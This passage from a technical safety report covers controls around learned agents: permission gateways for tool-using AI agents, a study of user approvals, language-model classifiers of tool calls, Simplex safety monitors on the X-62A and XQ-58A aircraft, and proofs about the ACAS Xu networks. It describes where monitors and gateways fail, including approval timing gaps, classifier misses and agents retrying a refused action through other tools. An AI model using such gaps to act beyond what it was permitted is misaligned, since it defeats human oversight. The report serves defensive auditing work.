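
If the gateway approves a command just before the permission ends, the command may take effect just after. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee holds only if the gateway either checks the handle again immediately before the action or processes approvals and withdrawals strictly in order.

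### Asking a person to approve

Many gateways refer doubtful calls to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 people with no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

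One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the person. People in the third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
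|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer than those who approved everything, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. Their difference from the second group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

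The rules were weak mainly because people avoided deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 were ones the person approved when asked. Every action that read private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked nothing these users had requested, but only 10 of the 35 users chose it.

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user. The failures occurred when people then approved almost half of them.

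Some of those approvals were probably sensible. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in the first group allowed. Without that action, the approval rates for the three groups would be 32%, 40% and 61%. The participants had nothing at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

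Trained plant operators would probably do better, but an auditor shouldn't assume so without testing them. The plant can add forbidden requests to the operators' normal work, with a block downstream to stop any that get through, much as flawed routes can be used to test the rover's drivers. The operators' confidence is a poor substitute for this test, since people in all three of Yan's groups reported a high level of control.

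### What was proved and what was measured

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 prevents changes that the policy forbids | A machine-checked proof covering anything a component might do | Hardware, configuration or a kernel version that doesn't match the proof |
| The Little Bird withstands hostile camera software | Attacks by expert testers, on the ground and in flight | An attack they didn't try |
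| SEAgent blocks prompt injection | No successful attacks on its benchmarks | A new kind of attack or a wrong label |
| PORTICO refuses expired permissions | A written argument about its design, and ten refusals in ten attempts | A coding error, or a call that bypasses it |

PORTICO's check follows fixed rules, so repeating the same attempt should give the same result. The remaining risk is that a different kind of attempt gets through, and repeating the first kind doesn't reduce that risk. If each attempt were an independent random trial, ten refusals in ten attempts would be weak evidence, because a gateway that let through 26% of attempts would still refuse ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

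Santos-Grueiro argues step by step that PORTICO's procedure never accepts an expired handle. The argument covers only the procedure, while the proof of seL4 extends to the C code and, on ARMv7, to the instructions the processor runs. PORTICO also depends on an operating system and a sandbox, which Santos-Grueiro takes as given.

Engineers could combine the two approaches by running the agent in one seL4 partition and the gateway in another, with the tools reachable only through the gateway. The HACMS team used a similar layout on a small quadcopter, where untrusted software could send messages to the flight computer only through a component that checked whether they were authentic. In such a design, the kernel's proof would support the claims that the agent cannot bypass or alter the gateway. Engineers would still have to verify the gateway's rules.

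Those rules are harder to write than a kernel's. seL4 only has to check which memory a program is trying to change. A gateway has to determine what a tool call will do, and a command such as "run this script" could do almost anything. PORTICO looks up each command in a catalogue of known effects. It refuses commands it cannot classify or requires explicit approval for them.

### When a language model classifies the calls

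Yan also built a gateway that uses a language model for this job. The model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and assigns labels such as "delete" or "spend". The gateway then applies the user's rules to those labels. (The 113 participants did not use this classifier, because Yan had fixed and checked the labels for their simulated day in advance.)

On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model's full set of action labels matched the human labels 69% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The gateway failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but many errors remained because the model had been confident about them.

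The labels could also change from run to run. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them got more than one action label. The same rule might therefore block a tool after one run and allow the same tool after another.

An agent that is refused one tool may try another, which makes the error rate more serious. Suppose five tools can delete the same record, and the classifier has an independent 14% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%.

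Such a gateway therefore brings a learned component back into the control. The rule "never delete" is fixed and readable, but it takes effect only if the model labels the call as a deletion. The decision then depends on model weights, which nobody can read like a logic diagram, and the gateway is no longer small enough to verify. It may not be tamper-proof either, because whoever writes a tool's description supplies the text that the model classifies. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

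A language model can still help prepare the rules. It can suggest labels for a few hundred tools, which an engineer can correct after running each tool on a disposable copy of the system. While the agent is working, the gateway would use only the corrected labels and refuse any tool without one.

The table must also stay accurate. Acharya and Gupta suggest storing a hash of each tool's definition and checking the definition against it before every call. The check would detect a new description or a new input, but not a change to the code on the tool's server. The plant should therefore run the server itself for any tool that can reach a safety function, and repeat the tests before installing an update.

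## Overriding a learned pilot: the X-62A test aircraft

A permission gateway can refuse an agent's command and leave everything as it was, but an aircraft in a dive keeps diving until something pulls it out. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research, has conventional software that can take control in such a case. This let engineers have learned agents fly it before anyone had shown that the agents were safe.

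### The ACE flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used dogfighting (air combat within visual range) as a test problem for learned agents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers first uploaded their agents to the X-62A in early December 2022.

The Air Force reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests in December 2022 alone, but its figure includes a second programme, in which agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. The agents flew for more than 17 hours that month, according to a Lockheed Martin release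 in I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the combat demonstrations continued in 2024.

A simulation study of the X-62A, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), gives an idea of what an agent could command. Its neural network set the power lever position, the roll rate and the load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity, or g). None of these commands moves a control surface directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lockheed Martin module that connects added software to the real aircraft. The module sends the software the aircraft's state and converts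 load-factor commands into pitch rates. Lower layers then calculate how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

This narrow interface helps an auditor, because an agent that can send only three numbers is much easier to replace with a test program than one that can run any command on a computer.

### Safety trips and safety pilots

The X-62A's main protection is a set of "safety trips" that date from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental control system, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Test Pilot School left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for AI.

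The figure of 200 comes from the trade press, but researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory describe the same mechanism. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, add that experiments must stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which gives the safety pilot room to recover.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight test with the agents counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. Gray was closely involved, but his judgement has a good basis, because the trips respond to what the aircraft is doing and don't rely on assumptions about the agent. Retraining the agent therefore doesn't weaken them. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers changed the software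 overnight and flew it the next morning.

That reasoning covers only changes to the agent. Kohler's phrase "flight-critical software changes" leaves unclear which programs the 100,000 lines belonged to. If any were in the module that converts the agent's commands, an auditor would want to see new tests of the interface.

Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI with a switch. Kohler writes that they never had to use it during the dogfights. He doesn't say how often the automatic trips operated, so his account isn't evidence that the agents always stayed within limits. Because the switch wasn't used, the dogfights also don't show that a pilot would have been quick enough. If 1,200 mph was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

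### The Simplex design

The X-62A's trips follow a pattern called Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit to their co-author Lui Sha. It has three parts:

- The learned controller flies the aircraft most of the time. Nobody has to verify it.
- The safety monitor is conventional software that checks the learned controller's output, or its effect on the aircraft, and can override it.
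- The backup controller is simpler and verified. It takes over when the monitor rejects what the learned controller is doing.

The monitor and backup must run where the agent can't alter them, for example in separate partitions like those on the Little Bird.

This design is attractive because engineers only have to verify the two simple parts. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours to show that an autonomous controller is safe.

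The design works only if the monitor switches while the backup can still recover. It is not enough for the aircraft to be safe at the moment of the check, since the agent keeps control until the next one and might send the worst command it can. Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. The monitor may leave the agent in control in state x only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ S

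where Reach(x, T) contains every state the aircraft could get into before the next check, T seconds later, whatever the agent commands.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 m/s towards a minimum permitted height, the floor. The backup can pull up at 20 m/s². Stopping the descent takes 50² / (2 × 20) = 62.5 metres.

The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the agent can add up to 10 m/s² of downward acceleration. If v is the descent speed, a the agent's extra acceleration and b the backup's upward acceleration, the height the aircraft needs is

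d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms give the height lost before the next check, 5 + 0.05 = 5.05 metres. By then the aircraft is descending at 51 m/s, so the backup needs 51² / 40 = 65.0 metres. The monitor must act at 70.1 metres above the floor.

A monitor that used 62.5 metres as its limit could act too late, because that limit accounts only for the pull-up. If it checked at 63 metres, it would leave the agent in control. By the next check, the aircraft could be at 58 metres and descending at 51 m/s, and the pull-up would then take it about 7 metres below the floor.

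The time between checks has a large effect:

| Time between checks | Height at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 63.3 m |
| 0.1 s | 70.1 m |
| 0.2 s | 77.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 101.9 m |
| 1 s | 145.0 m |

The 0.2-second row also applies to a monitor that normally checks every 0.1 seconds but sometimes misses a check because its processor is busy. An auditor should therefore use the longest possible gap between checks, not the average.

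The worst command may be a roll rather than a steeper dive. If the agent rolls the aircraft onto its side, the backup has to level the wings before it can pull up. If levelling takes half a second and the aircraft keeps descending at 51 m/s, it loses another 25.5 metres, so the monitor must act at 95.6 metres. An auditor who considered only the agent's pitch commands would set the limit too low.

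A monitor can be less cautious if it reads each command before the aircraft carries it out. At 68 metres, a monitor that assumes the worst possible command will take over even if the agent has just commanded the same pull-up as the backup. A monitor that reads the command could allow it, because the aircraft would be at 63.1 metres by the next check and would need only 57.6 metres to recover. This is valid only if the agent can't change the command before that check.

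### Guardrails on the X-62A

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that switch to a planned manoeuvre from monitors that filter, changing an unsafe command as little as possible. In September 2024 Singletary and his co-authors tested something between the two on the X-62A. Their software, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

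To choose λ, the software calculates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, a level turn of up to 180 degrees, began now. The smallest margin to any limit along that path is h, and while h is positive

λ = exp(−βh)

where β is a number the engineers choose. With β at 0.05 per metre, for example, the backup would have 5% of the control at a margin of 60 metres, 50% at 14 metres, and all of it when no margin remained.

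A human pilot flew all 14 tests and tried to break the limits. In one test he tried to climb above an altitude ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. In others he flew toward a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, and kept trying to bank towards it while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it.

Singletary and colleagues report complete success. The altitude and geofence limits held, but the measured load factor exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded load factor at 4 g on the slightly wrong assumption that the aircraft would never exceed the command. Singletary, who runs a company that develops such software, and his co-authors explain this openly and suggest a lower cap. The result gives auditors a good reason to record what the aircraft does as well as what the software commands.

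The proof behind Guardrails is also about a model of the aircraft, one that treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind. The proof assumes the controls are adjusted continuously, with no gap between checks. The flights are therefore useful evidence that these simplifications did little harm in the conditions tested.

### An audit of a learned drone

Air Force testers and MIT audited a similar interface on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft that learned agents first flew in July 2023. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to check whether the conventional software around it could handle every situation.

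The aircraft clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range. It also switched the agent off if speed or altitude went out of bounds, then levelled the wings and nose and gave control to a remote pilot. The analysis exposed three weaknesses:

- The limiter checked each command separately and kept no history. It would let through an unsafe combination of permitted commands, or a series of permitted commands that made the aircraft swing further each time.
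- The testers could not easily change the altitude and speed bounds for switching off the agent. They had no way to test the mechanism without flying at the real limits.
- The remote pilot's display showed "autonomy mode", but the agent was not always in control when that mode was on.

The second weakness is easy to avoid at the design stage. Guardrails had an adjustable floor, so testers could set the floor at 18,700 feet, higher than any mountain in California. If the software had failed, the aircraft would have hit an imaginary floor instead of the ground.

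The XQ-58A's design was already fixed by the time of the analysis, so the team had to deal with some problems through test procedures. Bowers and Thomas call these fixes "band-aids" and recommend doing the analysis during design. They suggest allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis.

### Testing with the agent removed

An auditor can test such an interface without reading the agent's weights, by replacing the agent with a test program, as with the reactor model. Engineers call this fault injection. They normally start in simulation, move to the real flight computer on the ground, and fly only the cases that need an aircraft.

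| What the test program sends | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme commands | The strongest downward command, starting just after a check | The backup takes over and the aircraft stays above the floor |
| Alternating commands | Full left roll, then full right, several times a second | The interface smooths the commands or hands over before the swings grow |
| Late commands | A command based on the aircraft's position half a second ago | The interface rejects it because of its timestamp |
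| Nothing | The messages stop, or the last one repeats | The backup takes over after a fixed delay |
| Malformed commands | Text where a number belongs | The interface rejects it and keeps running |

Timing matters as much as the command. In the worked example, the hardest test starts at 70.2 metres, just above the limit. The monitor leaves the test program in control, the program commands the steepest dive, and the backup takes over 0.1 seconds later. The aircraft should clear the floor by about 12 centimetres. If the margin is smaller, either the backup is slower than engineers assumed or the monitor checks less often than they assumed.

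Random commands are a poor substitute for extreme ones. If a program chooses between full up and full down every 0.1 seconds, its commands mostly cancel out and the aircraft hardly leaves its path. The chance of 20 consecutive downward commands is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). The Guardrails pilot was a much better attacker because he could hold the stick over as long as he liked. But he couldn't send a late or malformed message, so an auditor needs both kinds of test.

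Malformed values can get past checks that look sound. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether this value is greater or less than another number normally returns false. A rule that rejects a load factor if it is greater than 4 would therefore let "not a number" through, but a rule that accepts only values between 0.2 and 4 would block it.

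Unlike these tests, the switching-height calculation covers every command the agent could send, but it holds only if the aircraft model is right. Failed tests are the best way to find errors in that model.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

The usual rule, a sensible one, is that the safety monitor must not rely on the learned component. A monitor that has little information, however, must be cautious. Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in simulated cars. They started from an earlier design in which a verified program detects obstacles by lidar and stops the car if the neural network has missed one. The program has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

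Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use some of the network's outputs. Whether it may use a particular output depends on how that output relates to the function being monitored, in this case obstacle detection:

- **Independent outputs are allowed.** Neither function feeds the other. Lane detection is the paper's example.
- **Upstream outputs are not allowed.** If a learned program cleans up the sensor data before obstacle detection, a fault in it could mislead both the network and the monitor.
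- **Downstream outputs remain an open question.** A route planner uses the detected obstacles, so sending its output back to the monitor would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

To create faults, the researchers recorded the network's commands as it drove on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present to imitate a network that fails to detect the obstacle. Each design faced the same mistake, so the comparison is fair, but it covers only one kind of fault.

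With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the unmonitored network crashed in all ten runs, and both monitored designs stopped in time in all ten. With an obstacle in the next lane, none of the three designs crashed. The earlier monitored design finished the route in one run out of ten because it kept braking unnecessarily. The monitor with lane information usually just eased off the throttle, and the car finished in seven runs out of ten.

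Instead of braking at once, the monitor can also report the obstacle to the planner and request a new route, then brake if that route isn't safe. In a separate simulation with a different planner, the car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. On an aircraft, engineers would have to include the time spent waiting for a new plan in T. An extra 0.1 seconds would raise the switching height from 70.1 to 77.8 metres.

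The proof promises safety when obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues argue that this costs nothing, because a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. But their own formulas show that it does cost something if both fail. Suppose that

- a lane fault has a 20% chance of causing a crash by itself;
- a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing one in a car without a monitor;
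- a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the monitor.

If both faults occur, the probability of a crash is 20% with the earlier monitor, 40% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% with no monitor. The earlier monitor would stop for a lorry in the road regardless of where it located the lanes, but Synergistic Simplex might mistakenly place the lorry in the next lane and keep driving.

How much this matters depends on how often the two fail together. The paper counts functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both use the same camera, so glare could make the network miss the lorry and misplace the lane at the same time. An auditor should ask for the measured rate of joint failures before accepting lane detection as an input to the monitor.

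### Sensors shared by agent and monitor

Shared sensors are a problem for ordinary Simplex designs too. If the altimeter in the worked example reads 15 metres too high, the monitor acts when the aircraft is really at 55.1 metres. The backup needs at least 62.5 metres, so the aircraft drops below the floor even though the monitor and backup both work as designed.

Engineers can give the monitor its own sensor, ideally of a different type. Alternatively, they can add the largest possible error to the switching height, which would raise it to 85.1 metres, but they then need evidence that the error never exceeds the amount they added. Bansal and colleagues don't address this problem because they assume that all sensors work. An audit's test program should therefore send false sensor readings as well as bad commands.

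This has become more relevant to the X-62A. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not yet integrate real-world sensors. In April 2026 a learned agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. The infrared sensor adds a source of error for the agent, but it doesn't weaken the safety trips as long as they don't use its data.

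A second test programme that month put another supplier's agent on the aircraft and tried out enhanced safety rules that keep it within limits set by users. The next upgrade will add a radar. If engineers later want a rule about distance from other aircraft, they will have to decide whether the monitor may use the same radar as the agent.

### Handovers that nobody needed

A cautious monitor will sometimes take over from an agent that was about to act correctly. In the cars, this left a route unfinished. On the X-62A, Guardrails began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. The aircraft also bobbed up and down there while the pilot pushed against the limit, because control kept shifting between him and the backup. Giving the backup more control near the floor would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

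A monitor that switches completely can have a similar problem, because the agent may dive again as soon as it regains control. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" monitors, which keep control until the aircraft meets a stated condition, such as reaching a safe height. Latching stops the cycling but makes each unneeded handover last longer.

A handover can also unsettle the person who receives it. Gray said that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. A safety pilot without his experience might interfere with a recovery that is working.

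The greater danger is probably that a plant or an air force could respond to false alarms, and the handovers they cause, by loosening the limits, perhaps without repeating the calculation behind them. Uber's one-second braking delay was a similar response. An auditor can estimate the pressure to loosen the limits by running the monitor on recordings of normal operation and counting the handovers per hour.

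### When there is no safe backup

Simplex assumes that a safe backup action exists and that the system starts in a state from which that action works. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft flying in formation that is still at a permitted distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor should have acted before the aircraft reached that state. In a dogfight, the monitor may be unable to determine how early it must act, because the other aircraft can turn as well.

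A backup can also protect against one hazard while making another worse. Some of the Guardrails tests involved rapid losses of speed, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow. Without them, software that keeps the aircraft at a safe height could leave it flying too slowly. In the cars, the backup is a full stop, which is sensible in front of a parked lorry but not on a railway crossing. The proof also assumes that obstacles don't move.

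Landing illustrates the difficulty. The aircraft has to go below any altitude floor, so the monitor must use a different rule, such as climbing away if the approach goes wrong. But shortly after touchdown, there may not be enough runway left to take off again or to stop from the aircraft's current speed.

An auditor should therefore list each phase of operation and write down what the backup would do in it. If the auditor can't identify a backup action for a phase, the agent is in category 1 (autonomous) of MIL-STD-882E during that phase. The operator can keep the agent out of that phase, or slow the system down until a backup exists. Otherwise, the safety case depends on evidence about the network itself.

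## Proving limits on a neural network's output: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A mathematical proof is one kind of evidence about a network. Engineers can sometimes prove that the output of a small network with a few numerical inputs stays within a limit for every input in a given range, even though nobody can read the weights like a logic diagram. Much of this method grew out of work on a set of experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

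### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with neural networks that need less than 3 MB.

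The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until the two lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The networks give each advisory a score, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

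There is a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has 300 hidden units across six layers, with about 13,000 parameters.

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice somewhere between two tested encounters.

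### What an input–output contract states

An input–output contract is a statement that for every input in a certain region, the output stays out of an unsafe set. If N is the network, X the region and S the unsafe set, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form as

N(x) ∉ S for every x in X

A verification tool searches for an input in X that gives an output in S. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. If the tool shows that none exists, the contract holds.

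Katz and colleagues checked ten such contracts, which they call properties. These are some of their results:

| Property | What the contract requires | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
| 2 | Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
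| 3 and 4 | With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved |
| 5 | With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8 | With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

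The two kinds of violation had different causes. For property 8, the counterexample exposed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. For property 2, the contract was wrong, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory and the developers decided this was acceptable for a distant intruder.

A single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that one of the networks violates property 2 in at least 2.35% of the region, with inputs rounded to three decimal places.

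### A proof by interval bounds

The simplest way to prove a contract is to carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The contract is that y is at most 1.5 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | How to get the highest |
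|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 | Highest x₁ minus lowest x₂ |
| x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 1 | Highest x₂ minus lowest x₁ |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | Negative values become zero |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | Negative values become zero |
| y | 0 | 2 | Highest h₁ plus highest h₂ |

These bounds would prove only that y is at most 2.5, which isn't enough to prove the contract's limit of 1.5. The contract is still true, because y is the absolute difference between the two inputs, which never exceeds 1.

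The bound is loose because it allows both hidden units to reach 1 together, but h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, which makes h₂ 0. In a deeper network, each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before, so the error tends to grow. An auditor should therefore not treat a failed proof as evidence that the network is unsafe.

One remedy is to divide the region into smaller boxes and bound each one separately:

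| x₁ | x₂ | Highest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every input is in one of the four boxes, so y never exceeds 1 and the contract holds. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving every range gives 32 boxes, and halving again gives 1,024. A small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, so even the first halving gives 2^3072 boxes, and tools have to choose carefully what to divide.

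### Exact solvers and their cost

An exact solver can instead split the problem into cases according to whether each hidden unit is active, passing on its sum, or inactive, passing on zero. If h₁ is active in the example, x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so h₂ is zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If h₁ is inactive, y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Once the solver has fixed the state of every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and it can solve those exactly.

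With 300 units, there are too many combinations of states to try them all, but Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of them. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the unit into two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, proving property 1 on 41 networks took about 110 hours in total. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

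Tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. It bounds each unit's output with linear functions of the inputs, which gives tighter results than intervals, and divides the problem further when those bounds aren't enough.

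The field is also growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams and 25 sets of test problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets.

The tools themselves can be wrong. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from another leading tool, NeuralSAT, for being incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such penalties, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Despite that record, an aircraft manufacturer that used Vibecheck to replace other checks would have to qualify it as a tool that might miss an error.

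An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but cannot confirm in this way that no counterexample exists. For that claim, the auditor should ask for the same result from a second tool built by different people. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

### Conventional code around the networks

Each ACAS Xu proof covers one network, but ordinary software decides which network to run and how to use its scores. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advice. If a programmer assumed that the highest score did, as in many other neural networks, the aircraft would follow the worst advice available even though every proof was still valid.

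The step that chooses the network is another interface. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. If the actual time is 35 seconds, the software has to pick the network for 20 or the one for 50. An auditor can test this choice, and how the software reads the scores, with a few recorded cases at the boundaries.

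The contract also holds only for inputs inside its region. If a property covers distances up to a certain limit and a faulty sensor reports a larger distance, the proof doesn't apply. Conventional software therefore has to check the inputs before the network runs, and the auditor needs evidence that it does.

Ten properties leave much of the networks' behaviour unspecified, even for valid inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a way to find further input regions automatically. On ACAS Xu, the method found 177 regions with proofs. In 125 of them, the network could not choose a wrong advisory. In the other 52, the proof ruled out only particular wrong advisories. Engineers can use such regions as contracts when they verify the larger system, but they still have to find out how the network behaves between the regions.

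### Collisions in the closed loop

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft won't collide. The system issues a new advisory every second as both aircraft move, so a series of individually acceptable advisories can still end in a collision.

Suppose a contract requires a turn whenever an intruder is ahead and approaching. Two aircraft are 12,000 feet apart, flying straight at each other at 600 feet per second each. The network on one aircraft alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn, starting with left. Each advisory satisfies the contract, but the aircraft's heading only swings between 0 and 3 degrees. When the two aircraft meet after ten seconds, the turning one has moved sideways by about 160 feet. A steady left turn would have kept them more than 1,500 feet apart.

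Bak and Tran looked for such failures by working backwards from a near collision, which they define as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small groups by position, speed and heading.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them, keeping only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
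4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every group runs out of earlier states, the version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe. If any group leads back to a normal starting point, the researchers repeat the analysis with a finer grid until they prove the rounded version safe or find a collision in the original system.

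The analysis found collisions in the original prototype. This is strong evidence against the prototype because the collisions occurred even under favorable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. With tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft using the system, the analysis proved the rounded version safe under the same assumptions. That proof is weaker evidence, since real intruders turn and real sensors have errors.

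An earlier study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), had a more favourable result and verified the closed-loop safety of two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. The two results don't conflict, because those systems only imitate early versions of ACAS X and have their own networks.

Deliberately rounding the inputs may be useful to other designers too. A controller with two inputs and 1,000 permitted values for each has only a million possible combinations, so engineers can run the network on all of them. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as the product rounds its inputs in exactly the same way.

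### Rounding in the deployed arithmetic

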